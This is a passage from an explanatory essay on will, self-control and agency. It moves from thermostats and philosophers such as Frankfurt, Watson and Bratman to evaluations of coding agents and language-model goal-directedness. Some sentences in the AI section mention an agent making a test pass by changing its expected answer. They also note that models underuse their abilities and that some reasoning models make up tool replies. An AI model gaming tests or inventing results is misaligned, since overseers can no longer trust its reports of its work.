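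Carver and Scheier also proposed a second loop that measures how fast the first is closing its gap and outputs a feeling. Suppose a student has 40 pages to write in 20 days. If she writes one page a day, she is progressing at half the necessary rate and feels discouraged. If she writes three, she feels pleased and tends to ease off and spend the time on something else. So the theory covers moods and changes of priority as well as steady effort.

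We can build a small hierarchy from the heated room described earlier, which loses 100 watts for each degree of difference between inside and outside. Suppose electricity costs 20 pence per kilowatt-hour and the householder allows £10 a day for heating. When it is 0 °C outside, keeping the room at 20 °C takes 2,000 W, or 48 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs £9.60. If the weather cools to −2 °C, the heater needs 2,200 W and the cost rises to £10.56. A budget controller that compares the daily bill with £10 then lowers the thermostat's set point from 20 °C to 18 °C, which brings the heat loss back to 2,000 W and the bill back to £9.60.

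The budget controller changes the thermostat's target and never switches the heater itself. The house now regulates one of its own goals, which a plain thermostat can't do. We could add a savings controller that cuts the allowance when the householder's bank balance falls below a certain figure, and another controller that changes this figure when interest rates move.

However many controllers we add, nothing in the stack sets the top one's set point. People don't obviously differ from the stack in this respect, so this may not be why a stack can't amount to a will. Powers thought that people acquire and change their control loops through "reorganization", a process that alters the loops more or less at random while some vital quantity, such as blood sugar, is off target, and stops when the quantity recovers. Upbringing accounts for much of the rest. Nobody would have a will if having one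 required choosing one's highest standard without any earlier standard to guide the choice.

Jenann Ismael suggests a better test in *Self-organization and Self-governance*. She opposes the growing view that systems only appear to be centrally controlled in the service of their goals, and that science will eventually discard the idea of such control. She distinguishes a system that coordinates its parts in the service of goals it has formulated itself from a collection of parts that each act on their own. The stack of controllers falls between these. It coordinates its parts, unlike a flock of starlings, but it has formulated none of its goals, and adding another controller on top would not change that.

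### Wanting a desire to win

Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* gives an account of what the stack lacks. Sider defines its terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that produces action. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will.

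Frankfurt illustrates the difference between a second-order desire and a second-order volition with a psychotherapist who treats drug addicts and wants to know what their craving feels like. He wants to have a desire for the drug but doesn't want it to make him take any, so he has a second-order desire without the matching volition. A smoker who is trying to quit has a second-order volition, because she wants her desire to smoke not to make her smoke. Greenspan points out that readers often mistake this volition for a wish not to have the desire at all.

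Frankfurt calls a being without second-order volitions a wanton, and counts animals and very young children as wantons. A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on. Frankfurt holds that second-order volitions are essential to being a person. Peeters explains in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt offered this as an alternative to Peter Strawson's view that a person is anything with both mental and physical properties. Frankfurt thought Strawson's view made "person" mean little more than "human being".

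He compares three drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain. She wants to act on the desire to abstain, but she acts on the desire for the drug. The wanton addict may have the same two desires but has "no preference between them" (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2019), so she isn't defeated whichever one she acts on. The willing addict is glad to be addicted and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade.

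None of the three has a free will in Frankfurt's sense, the ability to have the will one wants. The willing addict has the will she wants, but she would take the drug even if she wanted to stop. A passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College describes such a match between the will someone has and the will he wants as "not his own doing but only a happy chance". Frankfurt still thinks that she takes the drug of her own free will and may be responsible for taking it, because she wants her desire for the drug to move her.

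The budget controller's target is a sum of money, so it has no second-order volition about the thermostat. It would leave the setting at 20 °C if better insulation had already cut the bill. A closer design would have a comfort circuit and an economy circuit that both send signals to the heater, and a supervisor circuit that records which of them has been controlling it. Whenever the comfort circuit has controlled the heater for an hour, the supervisor weakens the comfort signal. If we call the two signals desires, the supervisor's target is that a particular desire should prevail, which is almost exactly Frankfurt's definition of a second-order volition.

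Hardly anyone would conclude that the house is now a person. Searle would say that the signals aren't desires. But even if they were, it would be hard to believe that one more circuit had made the house a person.

### Why a higher desire should count for more

Gary Watson argued in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order volition is itself only a desire. If a smoker craves a cigarette, wants to quit, and wants the desire to quit to win, she has three desires instead of two. It isn't clear why the third should be more her own than the first two, since she could be as indifferent to it as a wanton is to them. A desire about the third desire would raise the same question.

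We can apply Watson's objection to the house by reversing the hierarchy. Suppose the daily allowance limits how much electricity the heater can use, and a comfort controller raises the allowance by 50 pence whenever the room stays below 20 °C for a day. When it is −2 °C outside, an allowance of £10 keeps the room at only 18.8 °C. After two increases the allowance is £11, and the room is back at 20 °C, which costs £10.56 a day.

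In the original house, the budget controller kept the room cooler to save money, whereas the comfort controller in this one keeps it warm at greater expense. In each house the upper controller prevails because someone wired it that way, so we can't conclude that the first house cares about money or the second about comfort. The householder may well have a view about which matters more, and could install either arrangement.

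Watson proposes replacing higher desires with values. In one of his examples, a squash player who is losing badly feels a strong urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet but sees no value in doing so. Watson thinks that people act freely when they can do what they value. He adds that people deciding what to do usually ask which action is most worth doing, not which of their desires they want to be moved by.

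The budget controller fails this test. Its setting of £10 has the same effect whether or not saving money is worthwhile, and no part of the device assesses whether it is. But a person's values don't always represent the person's own standpoint either, as Watson conceded in 1987. Someone may judge that going home would be best, yet stay for another drink and feel no conflict about it.

### Identification and plans

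In 1971 Frankfurt tried to stop the regress of higher desires by arguing that when a person identifies herself decisively with a first-order desire, this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving no further question to answer. Watson found this arbitrary. Frankfurt replied in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) by comparing the decision to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column twice and gets the same answer could go on checking forever, but she has good reason to stop if she sees no sign of a mistake.

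Identification was meant to explain which motives are a person's own. In a passage Scanlon discusses, Frankfurt compares passions with bodily movements. In one sense, every movement of a woman's body is hers, even the widening of her pupils, and so is every passion in her mind. Frankfurt wants a stricter sense in which some of her passions are external to her, much as some of her movements are not things she does.

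Harry Frankfurt's *The Faintest Passion* (1992) explains identifying with a desire as being satisfied with it. Someone is satisfied with a desire if, after reflecting on her state of mind, she has no inclination to change it. Satisfaction isn't a further desire, so it doesn't need another desire to endorse it. A budget controller has no inclination to change its setting either, but it isn't satisfied in this sense because it can't reflect on its state. Michael Bratman objected that an addict may have stopped resisting a craving only because she is depressed or exhausted, and it would be odd to say that this made the craving more truly hers.

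Frankfurt later gave love a larger role. In his lectures (Frankfurt, 2005), he says that humans seem to be the only things that can take themselves seriously, and he connects this with reason and love, which both motivate and constrain us. A father, for example, may find that he could not abandon his child. He didn't choose to love the child, but he would hardly regard this limit on his will as foreign. If that is right, a person's highest standard can be their own even if they never chose it.

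Bratman's alternative starts from how plans work. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argues that an intention guides later decisions as well as causing the next movement. A woman who decides in March to visit her sister in June turns down other invitations for that week, looks for a train, and doesn't reconsider the trip every morning. Bratman later extended this to policies about which desires to treat as reasons. For example, a man dividing an inheritance might decide to give no weight to his old resentment of his brother. Such a policy can represent where he stands without being a higher-order desire, because it connects his actions now with his actions next month and next year, and such connections help make them the actions of one person.

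This answers Watson well because it bases the policy's authority on what the policy does. It also identifies something the budget controller may lack. Suppose the frost continues and the controller responds only to the previous day's bill. It lowers the set point to 18 °C, receives a bill for £9.60, and raises the set point to 20 °C. The next bill is £10.56, so it lowers the set point again. The settings keep alternating, and the average cost is £10.08 a day, which is over the limit. Keeping the lower setting all week would cost £9.60 a day.

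An engineer can add that kind of stability with a timer, but a timer only controls how long the setting lasts. Bratman's policies are about what a person should count as a reason when she deliberates. The house doesn't deliberate, so such a policy can't apply to it.

Even for people, organising conduct over time may not be enough. A man can run the family firm for forty years, with all the planning this takes, and feel that none of it was really his choice. Someone else may drop all her plans one afternoon and feel that for once she has done what she wanted. Bratman requires that a policy not conflict with the person's other policies, which may exclude the man if he has policies that conflict with running the firm. This requirement doesn't help much with the woman, who isn't acting on a policy.

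### Holding one's thinking to a standard

People regulate what they think as well as what they do. In *The self-regulating mind* (2002), Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit argue that this is characteristic of human minds. They hold that any system with a mind must represent its surroundings and pursue its goals in the way those representations make right, at least in favourable conditions. A system may meet these constraints simply because it is designed to. A person can also represent some of them as constraints and regulate her own performance to make satisfying them more likely.

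An engineer could keep the lamp beside the thermostat from distorting its reading by giving it five sensors and having it ignore any reading more than three degrees away from the other four. This would work only because the engineer knew that a single odd reading is probably wrong. If someone put a lamp beside every sensor, the device would act on the false temperature, and it would have no way to evaluate the method.

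Suppose a mother hears that her son has stolen a car. She may notice how much she wants the report to be false, and realise that her wish is not evidence that it is. So she reads the police statement again, or asks a friend whether she is being fair. She accepts that she ought to believe what the evidence supports, and she can suspect that she is failing to do so.

A thermostat's measurement of how far the room is from the set point could be seen as representing a constraint, but it concerns the room's temperature, not how well the thermostat is working. The modified thermostat that checks whether its heater has warmed the room comes closer, because it tests the effect of its own output. It still can't assess whether the test is a good one, as the mother can assess whether her friend is a good judge.

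This ability seems more important than the number of levels of control, since a person with only a few levels could have it and a stack of a hundred budget controllers could lack it. But McGeer and Pettit's distinction doesn't show that the ability must consist of something other than control loops. Like a control loop, the mother compares her belief with a standard and acts to reduce the difference. She differs from simpler controllers because she represents the standard and can apply it to herself.

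McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, connects self-knowledge and responsibility with social practices in which people form and regulate their minds by shared norms and hold one another to account. For example, a woman who says she has forgiven her brother gives others a reason to expect her to act accordingly. If she then brings up the quarrel at every family dinner, they can object, and she has to change her behaviour or admit that she hasn't forgiven him. Part of the feedback she uses to regulate her mind comes from other people.

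### The small acts that make up self-control

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines self-regulation broadly, as people's ability to steer their thoughts, feelings and actions by their own goals or by external standards. This includes setting and revising goals as well as pursuing them. Self-control is the narrower ability to resolve a conflict between two motives by advancing one over the other. Someone may have to choose between helping a friend move house and resting at home, for example, so the conflict need not be between present pleasure and future benefit. "Cognitive control" refers to the processes that regulate attention, working memory and action.

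In *The atoms of self-control*, Sripada (2021) argues that people exercise self-control through many small acts of cognitive control. He starts from laboratory tasks in which a habit or impulse conflicts with the instructions. In the Stroop task, for example, people have to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue, but their habit of reading produces an urge to say "red". Sripada calls such urges "response pulses". They typically last a fraction of a second, arise whatever the person's goals are, and lead to a response unless stopped. Even after hundreds of trials, people still get the urge to read the word and have to suppress it each time.

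Sripada describes three kinds of control action that can stop a response pulse: inhibiting a movement, redirecting attention, and suppressing a memory or thought. A monitoring mechanism, probably in the brain's anterior cingulate cortex, detects when pulses conflict with a person's goals. Other processes estimate whether control is worth the effort. Suppose that finishing a page is worth 10 to a student, and that ignoring her phone raises her chance of finishing it from 60% to 90%. The expected benefit of control is then 3, so control is worthwhile if the burden of the effort is 2, but not if tiredness raises that burden to 4.

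Emotions and cravings last much longer than a pulse, but Sripada thinks they lead to action largely by producing streams of pulses. In his example, a man whose boss has humiliated him at a meeting sits seething in his cubicle. His attention keeps going to his colleagues' voices, the meeting replays in his mind, and he imagines telling his boss off. He can't directly switch off the anger or the biases it creates, but he can bring his attention back each time it strays and stop himself each time he feels the urge to speak. Self-control consists of skilled sequences of such acts.

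The evidence for this theory is suggestive but not conclusive. Sripada cites large meta-analyses in which people with ADHD, a disorder that involves poor self-control, score substantially lower on several of these laboratory tasks. In the general population, scores on the tasks correlate modestly with measures of self-control. Koi adds in *Attention and self-control* (2026) that people's scores on inhibition tasks aren't very stable from one test to the next and are of limited use for predicting self-control outside the laboratory.

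Sripada's account also excludes much of what people do to manage their desires. He imagines a woman with claustrophobia who can't make herself enter a crowded theatre, although she thinks she should. She is even more afraid of clowns, so she hires one to chase her in. She does what she thinks she should, but Sripada denies that this is self-control, because she never resisted her fear by mental effort. He says the same of a smoker who takes a pill that prevents all future cravings.

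Koi objects that counting only effortful resistance as self-control rules out some of the most successful strategies. In the marshmallow experiments that Walter Mischel and his colleagues ran at Stanford, children could have a larger treat if they waited. Many of those who managed to wait sang, played or fell asleep, so they had much less temptation to suppress. On that definition, the people who are best at self-control use it less than others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports growing evidence that such people rely more on good habits and on choosing their situations than on inhibition.

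For volition, Koi's broader view seems better. A man who takes another road home to avoid the pub has decided which of his motives will lead to action, just as much as one who walks past it and resists the urge to go in. The disagreement may not matter much if the question is only what to call "self-control".

Koi's main claim is that all these strategies depend on first detecting a conflict, which nobody does at will. A dieter who absent-mindedly eats a bag of crisps during a film may have plenty of willpower but never notice that there is anything to resist. She can make noticing more likely next time, for example by putting a note on the cupboard, but she can't choose to notice at the crucial moment.

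This raises Velleman's worry again that the agent disappears. Koi recalls that Dennett predicted in 1978 that researchers would break mental control down into "unconscious underlaborers". The philosopher Denis Buehler answers a related objection by arguing that the brain's executive system coordinates other systems without itself reasoning or making decisions, so it isn't a little person inside the head. Koi points out that this reply accepts Dennett's prediction. That seems fine, as long as we don't expect to find the person's decision in any one part. The man in the cubicle stays silent because of what he notices, remembers and cares about, and this can be his decision even if no single mechanism makes it.

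### Responding to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask what kind of control makes someone responsible. They use a type of example that Frankfurt introduced in 1969. A man decides to shoot someone and does so, unaware that a neurosurgeon would have made him decide this if he had shown any sign of hesitating. The man could not have done otherwise, but he still seems responsible, because the neurosurgeon never intervened. Fischer and Ravizza therefore look at the process, or "mechanism", that actually produced the action, and ask how it would have responded to different reasons.

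The mechanism must be the person's own. They think that it becomes hers when she comes to see herself as the source of her behaviour and as a fair target for praise and blame. It must also be moderately responsive to reasons, which involves two abilities:

- Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in an understandable pattern. If a man would consider £100 too much for a football ticket but £200 acceptable, his pattern makes no sense.
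- Reactivity is the ability to act on the reasons one recognises. Fischer and Ravizza require only that the mechanism would lead the person to act differently in at least one situation where she had sufficient reason to.

The second requirement is weak because people often fail to do what they know they should, and we still hold them responsible. The philosopher Alfred Mele objected that it is too weak. He described a man with agoraphobia who has not left his house for years, but would leave if it were on fire. Fischer and Ravizza argue that someone who can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. But it is hard to believe that this man is responsible for missing his daughter's wedding just because he would have run from a fire.

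Neither an avalanche nor a thermostat is responsible on this account. Snow has no mechanism for recognising reasons, so an avalanche follows the same course whether or not there are children below. A thermostat responds to cold whether or not the cold is a reason to turn on the heat. It usually is, but the thermostat would also turn on the heat if gas had leaked into the house and a spark could blow it up. The budget controller also responds to cost, but it would still lower the temperature if there were a sick child in the bedroom. Neither device could come to regard itself as a fair target for blame.

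A sceptic can reply that responding to reasons is only more elaborate control. We could give the house a gas detector, a monitor for the child's temperature and a rule for weighing both against the budget. Each addition would make the house behave more like a considerate householder. Sripada's research suggests that people also work by monitoring conflicts and weighing benefits against drawbacks. If we don't blame the house for its mistakes, the sceptic sees no reason to blame a person who has more sensors and better rules.

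The sceptic is probably right about the mechanism, but the difference may still be important. If we tell the householder that 18 °C is too cold for a baby, she can turn up the heating and also decide that £10 was a bad limit for a house with a baby. She doesn't need a separate rule for babies, because she understands what the limit was for. We can reasonably ask her why she kept the room so cold, since her answer may show that she had a good reason, and if it doesn't, our objection may change what she does next.

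This gives us a reason to hold her to account, but it doesn't show that she deserves to suffer if she ignores us. The philosopher Galen Strawson argues that nobody ultimately deserves blame, because people's actions result from how they are, and nobody can be the ultimate source of how they are. His argument resembles the earlier point that no controller in the stack sets the top set point. Fischer and Ravizza can answer that a person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it, even if she didn't create it. That plausibly justifies expecting an explanation or an apology from the householder, but it is much less clear that it would justify punishing her if the punishment benefited nobody.

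## Testing AI systems for feedback, models and adaptation

People use "AI agent" for at least three things. One is a large language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Another is a language-model agent, a program that runs such a model in a loop with a memory and tools such as a command line. Some people also count the training process that shaped the model as part of the system. These systems differ in where they have feedback, if they have any, so a claim about one may be false of another.

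### Following one repair

Suppose a program calculates the cost of heating a house for a day. If electricity is 20 pence per kilowatt-hour, running a 2,000 W heater all day costs £9.60. But the programmer divided by 100 instead of 1,000 when converting watts to kilowatts, so the program gives £96. A test runs the program and checks that the answer is 9.6.

If we paste the program into a language model without tools and ask for a correction, the model writes one and stops. Nothing runs the corrected program, so the model's answer is the same whether or not the correction works. The model does have a kind of loop, because each word it writes becomes part of the input from which it predicts the next. It may even write that its first idea was wrong and try another, but it can only compare text with other text. If we run the test ourselves and paste in the result, the model can respond to it,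 but the loop then includes us.

In a language-model agent, software does the pasting. The model writes a command to run the test. The software runs it and adds the result, 96.0 instead of 9.6, to the text the model receives next. The model then writes an edit that changes 100 to 1,000 and runs the test again. The result is now 9.600000000000001, because computers store most decimal fractions as approximations. The model adds a line that rounds the answer, the test passes, and the agent stops.

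This example has all the parts of a thermostat's loop. The test is the sensor and makes the comparison, 9.6 is the set point, and the edits act on the program. The response is much less fixed than a thermostat's, since the agent made a different edit after each failure. But the loop controls the test result rather than the program's correctness, just as a thermostat controls the temperature of its strip rather than that of the room. An agent could also make the test pass by changing the expected answer to 96. And if a colleague breaks the program the next day, the agent won't respond until someone starts it again, whereas a thermostat keeps correcting without being restarted.

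A language model can also do the job of a thermostat. In *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026), several models each receive the current temperature, the temperature of the surroundings and a set point, and return commands for a heater and a fan. Some trials penalize use of the heater or the fan, so the model has to balance accuracy against how much it uses them. These models are in a feedback loop only because the experimenters connected them to a sensor and a heater, and the same model has no such loop when it answers a question about poetry.

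*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that AI agents are built in the reverse order from animals. Brains are built for layered feedback control, with prediction as a by-product, whereas developers first train a language model to predict text and then add tools and software so that it can be used for control. Keeping the model separate from the software lets people change the tools and supervise what the agent does, but it also creates a bottleneck between the two. For example, if the cause of an error is in the first line of a long report and the software passes on only the last hundred lines, the model has to guess the cause.

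Training is a slower feedback loop. A model may attempt thousands of programming tasks while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. People's ratings can serve the same purpose as tests, and *When control meets large language models* (2026) reports that recent surveys treat such ratings as a closed-loop signal. During training, a failed test changes the model itself, so a later version might correct both mistakes in the heating program on its first attempt.

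*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) argues that an even wider system, made up of much simpler tool-using models, people and their environment, can have a kind of agency that emerges from their interactions. That may be right, but some of the system's parts are people, who are already agents, just as a thermostat's designers are.

### Whether a frozen model can adapt

In 2022 Kenton and colleagues applied their causal test for agency to programs that learn by reinforcement, meaning trial and error with rewards. The test is whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A reinforcement learner's policy usually stays fixed once training ends. If someone swaps the left and right buttons in a game, the program keeps pressing the old ones until someone retrains it. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but not, in general,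 the policy it produces.

The weights of a language-model agent also normally stay fixed while it works, but unlike the game program, it can cope when an action has the opposite of the expected effect. Suppose someone asks it to speed up the heating program, which has a setting called "cache" that makes the program slower because of a mistake in the code. The agent can turn the setting on, time the program, find that it has slowed down and turn the setting off again. This is the same problem as the heater that cools. The agent can handle it without changing its weights because the timing result is in the text that the model receives, so it affects what the model writes next.

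The agent's weights still define the same rule from everything in the text to the next action, and that rule always included turning the setting off after a bad result. In that sense its policy hasn't changed. But if this disqualified the agent, it would also disqualify the mouse on the ice, because we can describe a mouse as following one fixed rule from everything it has ever experienced to what it does next. If the mouse passes the test, it must be because experience of the ice changes its choice between left and right, and the agent's choice between on and off changes in the same way.

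Adaptation also depends on how long the change lasts. In *Discovering Agents*, the mouse learns from one trial to the next and cannot adapt to a change that affects only a single trial. If each timing of the program counts as a trial, the coding agent adapts after one. If a whole task counts as a trial, and the software clears the text between tasks, the agent may well turn the setting on again in the next one. An agent with a memory can write down that the setting works backwards and read the note next time. Adapting requires something that carries information about the effects of the agent's actions to its later choices, and a text file can do that even if the weights are frozen.

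Kenton and colleagues also note that people can easily be told in words that their actions will have different consequences. We can tell a language-model agent that the setting works backwards before the agent tries it, but we cannot tell a thermostat that its heater is now a cooler. Some agents may also not have frozen weights. Chai and Railton describe recent advances in "test-time training", which let agents adapt their reasoning and decisions during a task.

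It is therefore reasonable to say that a language-model agent can meet the condition, at least for changes whose effects show up in its text. A language model without tools meets it only if someone tells it what has changed. Experiments would have to establish how reliably real agents adapt.

### Measuring whether models try

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked whether language models use the abilities they have towards a goal they have been given. A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it fully. To separate these, they define goal-directedness as

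GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R_c is the best average result that its abilities allow. A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

One of their tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and every measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Suppose there are five blocks, and two picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model could average 17.4 centimetres by using its measuring ability fully, but actually averages 16.8, it gains 1.8 centimetres over random choice out of a possible 2.4, so its goal-directedness is 0.75.

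The noise makes repeated measurement worthwhile. If one block is 9 centimetres high and another is 8.5, a single reading of each puts them in the right order about 66% of the time, while averaging nine readings of each does so about 89% of the time. The models were told that they could measure as often as they liked.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four or five blocks and 30 runs of each task. They first measured each model's ability to do the parts of a task separately, such as estimating the height of one block. They then simulated how well a model with those abilities would do on the whole task and compared this with the real model's result.

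Most models fell short of what they could do. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got three readings above 10 centimetres, although no block was that tall. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it did not, and it built poor towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score.

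The length of the text didn't explain the shortfall. Gemini 2.0 Flash did a little better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it stayed well below what it could do. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model.

Another possible explanation for the missing measurements is that developers trained the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such a goal could conflict with careful measuring. A model that stops early might then be pursuing brevity effectively. The score covers only the goal in the instructions, so a low score could mean that the model is pursuing another goal or that it isn't pursuing any goal very hard.

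A simple system can also score high. An ordinary thermostat can only read the temperature and switch the heater, and it uses both abilities about as well as anything could, so it would score close to 1 at keeping a room at 20 °C. The measure is useful for comparing systems that have many abilities and may not use them all, but we can't use it to determine which systems are agents.

In another task, the models had to plan two towers of nearly equal height and then build them. One action in five failed at random, and one reply in five contained an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high for goal-directedness, although no model did the task perfectly. The failed actions resemble the mouse's slips on the ice, but the chance of failure stayed the same throughout, so the experiment tested recovery from disturbances, not adaptation to actions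 with new effects.

The eight models are now old. Everitt and colleagues also left out "thinking" models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, because these often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. Making up replies breaks the feedback loop, however well the model reasons.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a more recent experiment with one agent. The agent coped with changes that left a task equally difficult, and with goals that mattered only as a means to something else. It did worse as tasks got harder, and its behaviour was affected by cues that looked like goals but were irrelevant to the task. A thermostat's lamp is a cue of this kind. These results also support the view that the agent pursues goals fairly robustly but with gaps, so a simple yes or no about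 whether it is goal-directed seems rather uninformative.

### Models inside the model

In the same experiment, the researchers also used activation probes, which are small programs that learn to read information from a network's internal activity. They tested whether the probes could decode information relevant to the goal, both before and after the agent reasoned about its task. A well-known weakness of probes is that they can find information the network never uses. By our definition, an internal model has to be used to choose what to do.

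Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Probes of the model's internal activity could recover which player held each square. When the researchers changed that activity to represent a slightly different position, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position, so the model was using its representation of the board.

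Other networks do well with a much poorer model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on New York taxi routes. The networks almost always suggested turns that were possible, but the map the researchers reconstructed from their output contained streets that do not exist. When the researchers forced detours that a driver with an accurate map could handle, the networks often failed to reach the destination.

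These small networks were each trained for one job, so they show what training on sequences can produce, but not what is inside the models that run current agents. An internal model can be easier to identify in a language-model agent, which may keep a plain text file listing what each part of a program does, which tests have failed and which setting works backwards. The file represents features of the agent's surroundings, and the agent uses it to choose what to do. If we count the agent's memory as part of the agent, the file is an internal model, whatever the network contains.

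### How long a task agents can complete

Success at long tasks is indirect evidence that an agent corrects itself. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and each has a 1% chance of a mistake that will ruin the result unless corrected. An agent that never corrects its mistakes succeeds 37% of the time, while one that corrects nine out of ten succeeds about 90% of the time.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

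METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so this figure is a lower bound. The hours refer to how long the tasks take a human expert, not how long the agent runs, and the agent still fails about half the time on tasks of that length. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* notes that such tests begin when someone has already given the agent a task. They measure how well it carries out the task, but not whether it would start one at the right time.

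### The thermostat against the language model

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, whose four levels of agency we met earlier, has also turned to machines. Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, suggests that attempts to make AI more human-like could profit from studying how agency evolved, through a series of qualitatively different architectures. Second-hand accounts of what he thinks about thermostats conflict. Orange Pill Wiki's *Goal-Directed Agency* reports that a thermostat can have a feedback organisation that language models may lack, while You On AI Field Guide's *Michael Tomasello* reports that he thinks language models resemble thermostats more than living agents. Neither is a safe guide to his view, but the argument that puts the thermostat ahead is worth considering whoever holds it:

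1. To act for a goal, a system must detect the results of what it does and adjust its behaviour to them.
2. A thermostat does this.
3. A language model only continues the text it receives.
4. So a thermostat has an essential part of agency that a language model lacks.

This is a good argument about a language model without tools, but it doesn't apply to the coding agent, which detected that its first edit had left an error and made a second edit. A defender could reply that the model inside the agent only continues text, and that the loop belongs to the software around it. The same objection would apply to a thermostat, whose metal strip only bends. If we credit the thermostat with the loop that the strip, switch and heater form, we should credit the agent with the loop that the model and its tools form.

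Tomasello requires more of an agent than a feedback loop. *The Evolution of Agency*, the summary of a talk with the same title as his book, says that nature builds some organisms as feedback control systems that pursue goals, make informed decisions about how to pursue them, and monitor whether their behaviour is effective. The coding agent does something like each of these, while the thermostat makes no decision about how to warm the room. Neither is an organism, so someone who thinks that only living things can have goals will not count either as an agent.

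Chai and Railton take a view more favorable to the coding agent. They think there was hardly any intelligent agency in early versions of ChatGPT, which only reacted to prompts. But an agent that has learned your taste in films can check what is showing, read reviews and buy you a ticket without instructions for each step. They think most modern AI agents already have components for reasoning, planning, memory, tool use and continual adaptation. They consider agents that work with software, such as coding agents, commercially mature, whereas robots still struggle because they must constantly revise their plans and movements as the physical world changes.

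However, they describe language models' ability to reason about what would happen under other conditions as relatively shallow, and they leave open how far these models can go towards genuine logical reasoning. People still set most of the goals, so the agent's freedom is mainly in choosing sub-goals and plans.

### A score for agency

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* gives systems a score on nine general elements of agency. Each element counts as 1 if the system has it fully, ½ if it has it partly and 0 if it lacks it, and the score is the average. To be an agent at all, a system must have at least part of five of them:

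- a lasting intent
- perception of its situation
- an appraisal of how much the situation matters
- selection among permitted actions
- feedback that can change later behaviour

The other four concern whether to act without being asked, when to act, whether to hold back or ask instead, and whether the system leaves a record of what it did.

| System | Score on the nine elements | Appraisal | An agent? |
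|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 22% | None | No |
| Chatbot without lasting memory | 33% | None | No |
| Chat assistant with memory and tools | 39% | Partial | Yes |
| Program that learns a game by playing itself | 50% | At least partial | Yes |
| Coding agent with tools | 56% | Partial | Yes |

The thermostat fails on appraisal because it can't weigh how much the situation matters. Appraisal also has to draw on something the system keeps beyond its current input. The thermostat only partly meets the feedback criterion, since it senses the effect of its own switching but doesn't behave differently next time. The coding agent fully meets it. Before a risky step, the agent can also consider how the step would affect the project, then go ahead, test first or ask.

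These are judgements about typical designs, not experimental results. The percentages don't decide which systems are agents. A system with part of each of the five required elements and nothing else would score 28% and count as an agent, while the chatbot scores 33% and doesn't. A system with everything except appraisal would score 89% and still not count as one.

Nearly everything therefore depends on appraisal, and even a simple heating controller might have some. Suppose it stores how quickly the house warms up, predicts how comfortable the room would be in an hour, and weighs this against the price of electricity. Because it uses stored information and weighs degrees of comfort and cost, it seems to earn a partial mark. The scheme would then separate two kinds of thermostat, as Dretske's criterion did. That may be acceptable, but then the scheme doesn't support the general claim that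 thermostats can't be agents.

### What an experiment could settle

Much of this disagreement disappears if we drop the word "agent". Everyone here could accept that a coding agent revises its work after a failed test, that it waits for someone to give it a task, and that an ordinary thermostat doesn't weigh anything. Whether an agent must be able to appraise its situation then depends on what we want the word for. *The Embodied Hijack* distinguishes several forms of agency. It says that conversational language models have computational agency, which means solving problems in pursuit of a goal, but lack biological agency, which requires a system to maintain itself. Two people who disagree about whether these models are agents may therefore both be right, if they mean different kinds of agency.

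We also have some choice about which system we are discussing, but it has to stay the same throughout the argument. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that we have to consider both how a system is built and how it behaves. In the repair of the heating program, for example, if a person runs every test and pastes in the results, the text may be identical to that of an agent that runs the tests automatically. We can tell that a person closes the loop in the first case only by looking at how the parts are connected.

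Other differences are factual. Chai and Railton's claim that language models reason only shallowly about other conditions could be false, or true of some models but not others. These experiments also don't show how reliably agents notice that an action has stopped having its usual effect. An experimenter could test this by reversing a command's effect halfway through a task, without telling the agent, and counting how often the agent uses the command the old way before it adapts.

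## Whether AI systems have goals and a will of their own

Suppose the owner of an online art gallery asks a coding agent to make the site load faster, because slow sites lose customers, and the agent compresses the pictures to speed it up. Some philosophers think that all the goals here belong to the owner and that the agent has none.

### Goals that people stand behind

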